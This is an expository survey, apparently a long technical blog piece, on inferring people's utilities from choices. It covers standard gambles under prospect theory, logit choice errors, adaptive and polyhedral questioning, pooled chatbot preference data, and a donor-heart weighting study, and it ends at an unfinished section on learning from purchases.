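An agent can answer consistently and still mislead the standard gamble. Experiments going back to Maurice Allais in the 1950s found that people violate independence in systematic ways. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992, describes an agent that values gains and losses relative to a reference point and distorts their probabilities. It values a p chance of gaining x, and otherwise nothing, at g(p)·v(x), where v gives the value of money and g distorts the probability. Tversky and Kahneman used the formula

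g(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains. This makes small chances seem larger than they are and large chances seem smaller.

Suppose an agent with this g values every dollar equally, so v is a straight line with v = 1 at $100. The observer runs the standard gamble between nothing and $100. The agent is indifferent when g(p) = v(x), so the search ends at that p, and the observer records it as the utility of x.

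| Certain amount | True value | Recorded utility |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| $30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| $50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| $80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The recorded utilities suggest that an extra dollar matters most between $30 and $50 and very little near either end. That pattern comes entirely from g. More standard gambles wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an undistorted agent with the recorded utilities would give the same answers. The maximum utility split method uses the same kind of question, so it has the same weakness.

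A different kind of question does expose it. This agent prefers a certain $50 to a 60% chance of $100, because g(0.6) is about 0.47. By independence, it should then prefer a 10% chance of $50 to a 6% chance of $100. The recorded utilities predict the same preference, giving the two gambles values of 0.065 and 0.060. But the agent values the first gamble at 0.093 and the second at 0.144, so it chooses the 6% chance of $100.

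Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, keep the standard gamble but draw a weaker conclusion from each answer. They treat both v and g as unknown, so if the agent prefers x for certain to a p chance of the largest gain, they infer only that v(x) is at least g(p). They approximate both functions as piecewise linear, which makes each answer a cutting plane through a joint knowledge set for v and g. They choose the next question so that its plane passes through a central point of that set. Marketing researchers developed this approach in the 2000s for linear utilities.

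They ask similar questions about losses, which have their own distortion function. To put gains and losses on one scale, they also offer a choice between getting nothing for certain and a gamble between the largest gain and the largest loss. Under expected utility this step would be unnecessary, because adding a constant to every utility changes no choice. With separate distortions, the weights on the gain and the loss need not sum to 1, so the position of zero affects the agent's choices. In a simulated case, the estimated ratio between the values of the largest gain and the largest loss was 1.0185 after ten of these questions, and the true ratio was 1.0226.

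The questions about gains can't fully separate value from distortion. If h is any increasing function with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, then g(p) exceeds v(x) exactly when h(g(p)) exceeds h(v(x)), so an agent with distortion h(g) and value h(v) gives the same answers as an agent with g and v. Zhang and colleagues require diminishing returns for gains, which rules out some of these pairs but not all. For example, a straight-line v and its square root both meet the requirement. They show that their questions shrink the joint knowledge set, but by this argument the set can't shrink to the true pair. In their last group of questions, they use more varied gambles to narrow the value function, but they take the estimated distortions as given.

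An older two-step method by Mohammed Abdellaoui, which they cite, makes the distortion cancel. In the first step, the observer keeps p fixed and searches for the amount x₁ that makes the agent indifferent between two gambles. One gives x₁ with probability p and otherwise $10, and the other gives $100 with probability p and otherwise $20. Indifference means that

g(p)·[v(x₁) − v(100)] = (1 − g(p))·[v(20) − v(10)].

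The observer then puts x₁ in place of the $100 and searches for x₂ in the same way. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the step in value from x₁ to x₂ equals the step from $100 to x₁, whatever g is. A chain of such steps traces out v, and standard gambles can then reveal g. But each search starts from the result of the last one, so an early mistake affects every later step.

### Choices that run in a circle

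Distortion violates independence. Some agents also violate transitivity, and then no utility function fits even their choices among outcomes that are certain. The violation may involve only some of the options. For example, an agent that compares every pair of five desserts may prefer A to all the others and all the others to E, but prefer B to C, C to D, and D to B.

One way to fit a utility is to treat each choice as a utility difference of 1 and find the utilities whose differences fit these best by least squares. This splits the choices uniquely into a part that a utility explains and a part made up only of cycles. When the agent has compared every pair, each option's utility is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of options. Here A scores 0.8, E scores −0.8, and B, C and D, which form a cycle, tie at 0, so the rest of the ranking is unchanged. In a toy experiment, a small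 neural network trained on comparisons containing a cycle also gave nearly equal utilities to the options in it.

Another way is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, a rule that Chambers and colleagues proved reliable for random pairs. For the desserts, this means reversing one of the three choices in the circle, but the data don't determine which one. Finding the best ranking is also NP-hard, even when the agent has compared every pair, while the least-squares fit needs only a count of wins and losses.

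Whether it is better to reverse one choice or record a tie depends on why the circle is there. If the agent slipped once, reversing one choice can recover its real ranking, and a tie loses information. If the agent has no settled preference among B, C and D, a tie describes it better. Either way, the fitted numbers don't measure how much more the agent likes one dessert than another. A's lead over the middle three comes from counting wins, and it would change if the observer added more desserts to the list.

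## Agents who err at random, from 1959

When people face the same choice between gambles more than once, they choose consistently only about 75–85% of the time. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, take this average from earlier experiments. If every pair were equally hard, this rate would mean that people pick the gamble they prefer about 85–92% of the time. To infer preferences from such choices, the observer needs a model of the errors.

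### The logit

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a random utility model in 1927. Each time the agent considers an option, it perceives the option's utility plus a random error, and it picks whichever option seems best at that moment. Thurstone's errors followed the normal distribution, or bell curve.

In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, began with the choice probabilities themselves. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of picking x over y to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. It follows that each option x can be given a positive number v(x), and that the agent picks x with probability v(x) divided by the sum of the v's on the menu.

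Luce's axiom fails when options are close substitutes. Suppose an agent takes the car half the time and the red bus the other half, and the city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. But the agent would probably still take the car half the time and split the other trips between the two buses. This problem doesn't arise when every menu has two options.

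The economist Daniel McFadden connected the two approaches in the 1960s, while looking for a way to analyse how California's highway department chose freeway routes. The result was the logit model, which, according to the Nobel Prize's page *Daniel L. McFadden*, helped to predict how many people would use public transport. The formula is the same whether tastes differ between people, as in McFadden's account in ACCESS Magazine, or one person varies from moment to moment, as in Thurstone's model.

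The logit gives the errors a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the bell curve but has a heavier upper tail. The chance that an error is at most t is exp(−e^(−t/σ)), where σ measures the size of the noise. The choice then works like a race. For each option, let T = exp(−(u + error)/σ), so that the option that seems best has the smallest T. With Gumbel errors, T behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at a rate of e^(u/σ) per minute. The chance that x's event comes first is its share of the total rate, which is Luce's formula with v(x) = e^(u(x)/σ). For two options it becomes

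P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/σ)).

The odds of choosing x over y are therefore e^((u(x) − u(y))/σ), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the utility difference in units of σ. An agent that picks x 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so its utility difference is σ ln 3, or about 1.1σ.

### What errors reveal

An agent's errors show how far apart the options are in utility. Suppose it picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The utility differences are ln 3 and ln 9, so the step from C to B is twice the step from B to A. The observer can measure these relative sizes without offering any gambles. The observer can also test the model, which predicts that the agent will pick A over C with odds of 27 to 1, or 96.4% of the time.

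The measurement depends on the assumed distribution of errors. If the errors are normal, as Thurstone assumed, the same two rates imply that the larger step is 1.9 times the smaller one, and the agent is predicted to choose A over C 97.5% of the time. The observer would need to repeat that comparison more than a thousand times to tell the two predictions apart.

The observer also can't separate the utility difference from the noise. An agent that picks x 75% of the time may care a lot and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. Chen and Liu estimate utility for money, on a scale from 0 to 1, together with σ, by finding the pair that makes the observed answers most probable. They restrict the shape of the utility function in the same way as the maximum utility split method.

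If some permitted utility function fits every answer, a smaller σ always fits at least as well, so Chen and Liu have to set a minimum σ. If no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best fit is pure noise.

### What errors cost

The simplest protection against errors is to repeat the question and go with the majority. Suppose the agent picks its preferred option with probability p each time, and its errors are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the preferred option fails to win a majority of n answers is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). To bring this below 5%, the observer needs

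n = ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²)

repeats. That is 24 at a rate of 75% and about 15,000 at 51%. The inequality is cautious, and exact calculation gives 9 and about 6,800. But on either count, halving the distance between p and ½ takes about four times as many repeats. People may also remember their last answer and repeat it, so that asking again adds less than the formula assumes.

Binary search makes this worse because it moves towards questions where the agent is nearly indifferent. In the two-attribute example from the first section, the agent's weight was 0.3, and the utilities of the two options differed by |0.3 − m|. With noise of σ = 0.1, Hoeffding's bound gives the following numbers of repeats for the same four questions.

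| m | Utility difference | Chance of a correct answer | Repeats for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 88% | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 62% | 100 |
| 0.375 | 0.075 | 68% | 47 |
| 0.3125 | 0.0125 | 53% | 1,538 |

The search now takes about 1,700 answers instead of four, and each step still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

The observer can estimate w much more accurately from those answers by fitting the logit to all of them at once than by trying to settle each question separately. When m is close to w and the observer knows σ, the estimate of w has a standard error of about 2σ/√n. With σ = 0.1 and 1,700 answers, that is about 0.005. A standard error of 1/1024 still takes about 42,000 answers, while an exact agent would reveal w to that precision in ten.

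An observer who only wants to act well can often stop early, because a mistake on the last question in the table leaves the agent only 0.0125 worse off.

### Which comparisons are worth asking

The question that is hardest to settle by majority vote, one where the agent picks each option about half the time, is also the most informative about w. A small change in w alters the agent's rate of picking an option most when that rate is 50%, and hardly alters it at 99%. Statisticians measure how informative an answer is with the Fisher information, which for one answer is p(1 − p)/σ², where p is the rate. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, 0.19 at 75% and 0.01 at 99%.

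With several attributes, the direction of the comparison matters too. Let x be the difference between the two options' attributes, and measure utility in noise units. Each answer contributes the matrix p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and these matrices sum to the information matrix. Its inverse, Σ, approximates the observer's remaining uncertainty about the weights. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives three ways to choose queries using Σ. The observer can minimise the average variance of the weights (A-optimal), shrink the volume of the region where they probably lie (D-optimal), or reduce uncertainty in the direction it knows least about (E-optimal).

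Under the D-optimal rule, the value of a new comparison is

log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx),

where xᵀΣx is the observer's uncertainty about the utility difference between the two options. Suppose the variance is 0.01 for the first weight and 1 for the second. A 50–50 question about the first attribute then gains 0.0025, while a question about the second gains 0.086 even if the agent picks one side 90% of the time. The formula also rules out comparing an option with itself, which would give a 50–50 split but has x = 0.

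The observer doesn't know p in advance, so it has to use an estimate. Chen and Liu leave p out and build their matrix only from the differences between the lotteries' probabilities. An example shows why the matrix matters. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1, $50 has a utility of 0.65, and σ is 0.1. Offered $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, the agent takes the $50 about 82% of the time. From that rate the observer learns only that the utility of $50 is 0.5 + 1.5σ. It could be 0.65 with σ = 0.1 or 0.8 with σ = 0.2, and the observer can't tell which by repeating the question. It can tell by asking a second question, with an 80% chance of $100. The agent now takes the $50 only 18% of the time. The two rates are equally far from one half, so the agent would be indifferent at a chance midway between 50% and 80%, which is 65%.

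For lotteries over N amounts of money, Chen and Liu prove that the error after K answers is of order √(N/K), with utilities measured in units of the noise. This requires the smallest eigenvalue of their matrix to stay above a fixed positive level. That eigenvalue measures how much the questions reveal about the combination of utilities they cover least. If it is zero, because the questions repeat or combine earlier ones, the error may never shrink to zero.

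The condition is reasonable for a fixed list of amounts, but it can't hold if the observer keeps adding new ones. The matrix has N − 1 eigenvalues that sum to at most 2, so the smallest is at most 2/(N − 1), and the error bound is then at least of order N/√K. Chen and Liu suggest a questionnaire that adds one amount per round, for a total of roughly N²/2 questions. That isn't enough for the bound to shrink to zero, because the number of questions would have to grow faster than N².

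The bound is also very loose for careful agents. It contains the factor 2 + 2e^(2/s), where s is the smallest noise level the observer considers possible. If s is 0.1, this factor is nearly a billion.

### Decisions under uncertainty

An agent can also be uncertain about the facts and still choose without error. Laidlaw and Russell show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that this uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer. They study inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches an agent's yes-or-no decisions and infers how the agent weighs a wrong yes against a wrong no.

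One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one carries a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q given the evidence, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. The doctor therefore treats whenever q is above c. If every patient were clearly sick or clearly healthy, all doctors would make the same decisions, and the observer would learn nothing about c. The observer can infer c from decisions about borderline patients, much as the utility of $50 is inferred from choices in the standard gamble.

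To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. The reason is that the observer needs at least one patient just below c and one just above it. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, it takes ten times as many. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Because the doctor makes no random errors, halving ε only doubles the number of decisions.

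The observer and the doctor must both know q for every patient. Laidlaw and Russell relax this requirement for the doctor. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same formula applies with the probabilities adjusted to that evidence. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions can grow with 1/ε², and a further technical condition must hold. Other systematic biases can make preferences impossible to identify.

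An observer could also use the method to check for unequal treatment. Estimating c separately for insured and uninsured patients can show whether the doctor weighs mistakes differently for the two groups.

### Several people who look like one

Suppose 80% of the answers to a question favour x over y. They may come from one agent whose utility for x exceeds its utility for y by ln 4 noise units, or from a population in which 80% of people always prefer x and 20% always prefer y. In the second case nobody makes a mistake, and the 80% doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one option to the other.

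Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effect of fitting one logit to such pooled answers, a common step in training chatbots. In their example, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information has a utility of 10 for low-income users, who make up 20% of the total, and −1 for everyone else. Its average utility is 1.2, so showing it does more good than harm. But 80% of the answers are against it, so the fitted utility is negative.

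Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count, the average rate at which an option beats the others. This is because the best fit must match each option's total number of wins, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the utilities finite. The least-squares method for circular choices ranks options the same way.

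The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other options 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so the fit puts B first. If the observer drops C, which nobody ranks first, the fit puts A first. A may also have the highest average utility if the 60% like it much more than B or C.

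A model fitted to pooled choices still ranks options by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. In general, though, no method can recover this ranking from comparisons alone. For example, low-income students would give the same answers if the grant information were worth 1 to them, but its average value would then be −0.6.

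Asking each person twice can show whether the variation in a group's choices comes from error or from differences in taste. If everyone has the same 80% chance of picking x, two independent answers from one person agree 68% of the time. If 80% of people always pick x and the rest always pick y, each person's two answers always agree.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* develops this idea for people with linear utilities, each with a weight vector of length 1. The observer asks each person to make one comparison, in a direction drawn at random. The directions to which a person would answer yes form the half of the sphere centred on that person's weights, so on average they point towards those weights. To estimate the average weight vector, the observer adds up the directions that received a yes, then divides the sum by the number of people and a known constant. On the order of d/ε² people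 are enough to bring the estimate's error below ε.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because giving every weight vector the same length fixes the scale of each person's utility.

An observer who asks each person only one question cannot learn how much tastes vary. If half the population has weights close to w and the other half close to −w, every question splits the answers evenly, whatever w is. With two questions per person, the observer can estimate how far tastes spread in each direction, again from on the order of d/ε² people, up to a logarithmic factor. In principle two questions are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, but the finer details require many more people. For the third moments, which describe how lopsided the distribution is, the bound on the number of people grows as d² if each person answers three questions and as d¹¹ if each answers two.

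Records of purchases have the same problem, because if the buyers have different linear utilities, there may be no weight vector that fits every purchase, and the knowledge set is then empty. Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, assume that tastes cluster around an average direction, and they estimate both the direction and how tightly tastes cluster. With n goods and T purchases at random prices, the error is of order n log T/√T, provided that different distributions of taste lead to measurably different purchases. Each buyer contributes only one purchase, so the estimate of the spread relies on the assumed shape of the distribution. Birge and colleagues leave open how an observer who can set the prices should choose them when tastes vary.

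## Choosing each comparison in light of earlier answers, from 2004

An observer who sees each answer before picking the next comparison can avoid questions whose answers it already knows. With two attributes, the best question is easy to find because the knowledge set is an interval, which the observer can cut in the middle. With more attributes, the set is a solid with many flat faces, and the observer must choose a point for the cut to pass through and an angle. Except where errors are discussed, the agent in this section has a linear utility and chooses without error.

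### Where to cut

A comparison between x and y cuts through a weight vector c when an agent with weights c would be indifferent between the two. The observer can cut through any point by offering two options that are equally good under those weights, and a natural point to choose is the knowledge set's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex solid leaves between 1/e (about 37%) and 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the volume on each side. Such a question therefore removes at least about 37% of the knowledge set, whatever the agent answers. Sixteen questions are enough to shrink the set a thousandfold, compared with ten if every cut were even.

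As with the thin rectangle in the first section, a knowledge set with a small volume can still leave a weight undetermined. Suppose there are three attributes, so the knowledge set starts as a triangle, and the observer asks only about trade-offs between the second and third. The first question splits the triangle along the line from the corner where the first attribute has all the weight to the midpoint of the opposite side. This line passes through the centre of gravity and halves the area. The remaining triangle has the same corner and can be split in the same way. After ten answers the area is 1/1024 of the original, and the observer knows almost exactly how the second and third weights compare. But the remaining sliver is as long as the original triangle, so the first weight could still be anything from 0 to 1.

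An observer who picks its own questions can avoid this by changing the angle, but in the problem Lobel and colleagues study, an adversary sets the directions. They therefore stop counting the thickness of the knowledge set in any direction where it is already thin. They replace the set with a cylinder that keeps the set's shape in the other directions, and relate the cylinder's volume to that of the original set. For the sliver, this means measuring progress by its length.

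### Questionnaires for shoppers

In conjoint analysis, market researchers ask shoppers to choose between product profiles, then infer a weight for each feature from their choices. In their 2004 paper *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester proposed basing each shopper's questions on that shopper's earlier answers.

1. Find the analytic centre of the knowledge set, the point with the largest product of distances to the faces. A computer can find it much faster than the centre of gravity.
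2. Draw an ellipsoid around the set, centred on that point, and find its longest axis.
3. Take the two weight vectors at which this axis leaves the knowledge set.
4. For each of these two vectors, find the product it ranks highest among those whose utility at the centre is at most some number D. Offer the shopper these two products.

The limit D makes the two products about equally good at the centre of the set, so the cut passes close to the centre. Shoppers at opposite ends of the longest axis would give different answers, so the cut tends to shorten the set where it is longest. Toubia and colleagues tried the method on the design of executive education programmes. On the web, 354 people answered questions that each offered four profiles.

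The method works well in practice, but nobody has proved that it always narrows the knowledge set to a point. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, give two reasons. First, the difference between the best products for the two ends of the axis needn't be parallel to the axis, so the cut may be tilted, and one cut may be nearly parallel to the last. Second, the ellipsoid helps choose a direction but doesn't limit how far the true weights can be from its centre.

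Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) report in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that polyhedral questions made the estimated weights more accurate when shoppers made few errors, but not when they made many. After a wrong answer, the method designs every later question for the wrong region of possible weights. To reduce this problem, they allow for the chance of an error when designing each question.

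### Cuts at right angles

Wei and colleagues obtain a guarantee by choosing the cuts first and then finding products that produce them. They draw the smallest ball that contains the knowledge set, make d − 1 mutually perpendicular cuts through its centre, and start again with a new ball around what is left.

The proof concerns only the ball. The cuts divide it into equal pieces, and the answers show which piece contains the true weights. With three attributes the ball is a disc and each piece is a quarter of it, which fits inside a disc 0.71 times as wide. In general, each round of cuts multiplies the radius by at most

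√(1 − 1/(d − 1)).

With six attributes, this is 0.89 for every five questions. If nothing is known about the weights at the start, the formula guarantees an error below 0.05 after 165 questions. That number grows roughly as d² log(1/ε), compared with d log(1/ε) for the counting bound.

In their worked example, the true weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The starting triangle, plotted by the first two weights, fits in a circle of radius 0.71 whose centre lies on the triangle's edge. The first two cuts reduce the radius to 0.45 but remove only half of the area, whereas two cuts through the centre of gravity would have removed at least 60%. The method removes less volume per question so that it can guarantee a reduction in width. In numerical tests on linear utilities, Wei and colleagues found that it converged about as fast as the older polyhedral method.

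A cut depends only on the difference between two products, so the observer has some freedom to choose a pair that is easy to compare. The pair (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4) gives the same cut as the pair (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) and (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). Wei and colleagues note that the first pair is easier, though the second may look more like real products.

### Stopping when the possible loss is small

An observer that only has to make one good choice can often stop asking questions before it knows the weights. Suppose there are two attributes whose weights sum to 1, and earlier answers have placed the first weight, w, between 0.25 and 0.5. The observer must choose X = (1, 0.2) or Y = (0.3, 0.8) for the agent. The utility of X is 0.2 + 0.8w and that of Y is 0.8 − 0.5w. Choosing Y loses at most 0.05 compared with choosing X, when w = 0.5, while choosing X could lose as much as 0.275 compared with choosing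 Y, when w = 0.25.

This worst-case loss is the option's maximum regret, here for a single decision. Under the minimax regret rule, the observer picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is Y. If a loss of 0.05 is acceptable, the observer needs no more questions. Otherwise it can ask the agent to choose between Y and X, and the answer either confirms Y or replaces it.

*Regret-Based Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2005) applied this rule to problems such as configuring a product, where some combinations of features are impossible. Each question asks whether one number in the agent's utility function is above a given bound. One strategy for choosing questions provably reduces regret quickly, but in tests, rules of thumb without such a guarantee found the best configuration, or one close to it, with far fewer questions.

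An observer can keep regret small without knowing the agent's weights precisely. Zilberstein and colleagues calculate the loss when the observer can choose any profile of unit length with non-negative attributes. The best such profile points in the direction of the agent's weights, and the agent loses ε²/2 if the observer chooses a direction at distance ε from it. An observer who accepts a loss of 0.05 therefore needs the direction only to within 0.32. One who needs the direction to within 0.05 has to reduce the maximum regret to 0.00125.

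### Random pairs and chosen pairs

Ge and colleagues compare an observer who must learn from random pairs with one who picks them. As the first section noted, random pairs are enough to predict the choices of an agent that makes no errors. Each pair gives a point x − y, the agent's weights define a plane through the origin, and the agent's answer shows which side of the plane the point is on. Learning to predict therefore means finding a plane that separates the two kinds of answers, a standard problem in learning theory. To predict all but a fraction ε of choices with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs on the order of

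(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

pairs. With six attributes, an error of 5% and 95% confidence, that is about 180, before an unknown constant.

The same pairs may never reveal the weights. If one option in every pair is better on all attributes, two weight vectors √2 apart can fit every answer, so any estimate is at least about 0.71 from one of them. This is a worst case, and pairs that vary in every direction do narrow the knowledge set.

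Errors can make such one-sided pairs informative, because how often a logit agent picks the worse option depends on the utility difference. For this case, Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that the error in the estimated weights shrinks as √(d/n) after n answers if the pairs vary enough in every direction.

But errors can also make prediction impractical. The aim here is to predict which option the agent prefers, not which one it will pick. Under the logit, or with normally distributed errors, an agent facing a near-tie chooses almost at random. Ge and colleagues imagine a source that keeps offering the same near-tied pair, which the agent judges correctly with probability ½ + e^(−1/ε). For ε = 0.1, this is 0.500045. By the majority-vote formula for repeated questions, the observer would need about 730 million answers to be 95% sure which option the agent prefers.

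This result reflects the measure of error more than any harm to the agent. With logit noise of size σ, the two options in that pair differ in utility by about 0.0002σ, so the agent loses almost nothing if the observer picks the wrong one. As in the two-attribute example, an observer with a good estimate errs only on near-ties. If the estimated weights are within ε of the true ones, the true utilities of two wrongly ranked options differ by at most ε times the distance between the options. Ge and colleagues also show that prediction becomes feasible again, with a number of pairs polynomial in d and 1/ε, if near-ties are rare and the pairs are spread out smoothly.

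When the observer picks the pairs, the axis-by-axis search of Ge and colleagues recovers the weights in O(d log(d/ε)) questions. It narrows the range on each axis to 2ε/√(d − 1), so the weights still consistent with the answers fit in a box whose centre is within ε of the true weights. With six attributes and ε = 0.05, each of the five axes takes at most five questions, so the search takes at most 25.

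To handle agents who err, they repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the vote is too close, they conclude that the true weights lie near that cut and move on to the next axis. With noise of σ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 8,000 repeats of each question, or 200,000 answers in total. As with a single weight, fitting one model to all the answers should take far fewer.

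### Working out answers without asking

So far the observer has been free to invent options. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who can compare only options from a fixed list and wants to find the one the agent likes best.

Their method relies on inferring some answers from earlier ones. Suppose the agent prefers (3, 1) to (1, 2). Then two units of the first attribute are worth more to it than one unit of the second, so three units are worth more than one and a half. It must therefore prefer (3, 1) to (0, 2.5), and the observer doesn't need to ask about that pair. More generally, if the agent has sorted some options from best to worst, subtracting each option from the one ranked just above it gives a difference that the agent values at zero or more. Any sum of positive multiples of these differences is also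 worth at least zero to the agent. Cohen-Addad and colleagues call the set of all such sums the envelope of the order.

The conic dimension of a list, k, measures how long an observer can go without such a shortcut. It is the length of the longest sequence of options in which the order of the earlier options never determines how the next one compares with the first.

1. Pick about 2k of the remaining options at random.
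2. Ask the agent for enough comparisons to sort them, which takes on the order of k log k.
3. Discard every option that the sorted order shows to be no better than the best one in the sample.
4. Repeat until only a few options are left, and sort those.

Each round discards at least half of the list on average. Suppose the sample is drawn by going through all N remaining options from best to worst and including each with probability 2k/N. An option survives if the sampled options before it don't determine how it compares with the best one. Every survivor that enters the sample extends a sequence of the kind that defines the conic dimension, so at most k can enter. Each survivor enters with probability 2k/N, so the expected number of survivors is at most k ÷ (2k/N) = N/2. The whole search therefore takes on the order of k log k log N comparisons.

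For bundles of n items whose values add up, k is at most on the order of n log n. The number of comparisons therefore grows roughly as n², even though 20 items make more than a million bundles. The observer may still need a lot of computing time, because finding the best permitted bundle can be NP-hard even when the items' values are known.

### Combining the two methods

Zilberstein and colleagues use this search, which they call sieving, to learn weights. Their list is a fine grid of unit-length profiles. Finding the agent's favourite among these also gives its weights. The expected number of questions is at most on the order of

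d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)).

That is far above the counting bound, so they start with up to 30 questions of another kind. Each compares two profiles that score equally under the weights at the analytic centre of the knowledge set and differ in the direction where the weights seem least certain. If the set is small enough by then, the questionnaire ends. Otherwise sieving begins, and it also discards any profile that no remaining weight vector ranks above the current best.

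They tested the methods on simulated agents with six attributes, using 20 random weight vectors for each level of accuracy and at most 250 questions. Random questions never reached the target accuracy. Sieving alone took more than 100 questions at the finer levels, and cuts through the analytic centre took up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer questions than sieving alone, analytic-centre cuts or minimax regret, and about as many as the axis-by-axis search of Ge and colleagues.

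In the next simulations, a random amount of up to δ distorted each comparison, so the agents made errors. The axis-by-axis search, run without repeated questions, had the largest error, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. The hybrid is designed to tolerate some error. In its first phase, an answer rules out only weights that contradict it by more than a small margin. In its second phase, the hybrid limits how many multiples of earlier answers it can add together, because each multiple also multiplies the error. Even at δ = 0.1, the hybrid's error stayed below 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between two directions, though the target was 0.05.

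### Forty questions about donor hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues then gave the hybrid questionnaire to volunteers from academic communities, 14 of whom had doctorates. Their interface showed pairs like the one below. The last column gives the average weight over the 26 people who finished.

| Outcome | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
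| One-year survival of patients still waiting | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Miles a heart travels | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

Some participants finished in the first phase. Nearly half of those who started, 22 people, gave up. Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study, so the average of 39.8 questions and the average weights both leave them out. If they left because they found the comparisons hard, the accuracy figures are probably too favourable as well.

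The next table shows how often the learned weights matched each participant's ten test answers. A mismatch still counts as correct if the two options' values under those weights are within the tolerance of each other. The last column leaves out the 12 comparisons that participants called too close to decide.

| Tolerance | All comparisons | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
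| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

A tolerance of 0.1 is generous. On the study's scales, someone with the average weights prefers option B in the first table by only about 0.08, although the interface showed B with 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, so a wrong prediction about that pair would count as correct. If the test pairs were spread evenly over the possible profiles, roughly half would fall within 0.1 for a typical participant, and random guessing would score about 75%.

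The study's case for a linear utility rests partly on the first section's exponential bound for arbitrary more-is-better utilities. In the proof, two agents each have a private list of acceptable options, and every listed option is good on exactly half of the attributes. Finding the best option for both requires determining whether the lists overlap, which is known to take communication proportional to the number of possible entries. The heart study has six attributes, which allow only 20 such options, so this argument only weakly supports using a linear utility there.

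They also tested linearity directly. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave language models these explanations along with the earlier answers. The models predicted at most 79.2% of the test answers, while the linear weights predicted 82.3%, a difference of four answers out of 130. This result provides no evidence that the explanations contained preferences the linear form had missed, but the sample is too small to rule out such preferences.

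Finally, they used the average weights to train a policy for allocating hearts, and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current US rules. A simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient with the most life-years to gain, achieved 92% without using the weights.

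## Learning from purchases at changing prices, from 2006

Shops can see what customers buy as prices change, but they seldom ask customers to compare pairs of products. If the recorded purchases satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem gives a concave utility function that fits them. That function may not predict what customers will buy next, which is usually what a shop wants to know more. It also has one plane for every purchase, so it grows with the record instead of summarising it.

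Beigman and Vohra's *Learning from Revealed Preference* (2006) treated predicting purchases as a problem in learning theory. Prices and budgets are drawn at random from a distribution the observer doesn't know, and the observer must predict purchases at new prices and budgets drawn from the same distribution. Except where errors are discussed, the agent in this section always buys what it most prefers within its budget.

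### A perfect fit that predicts nothing

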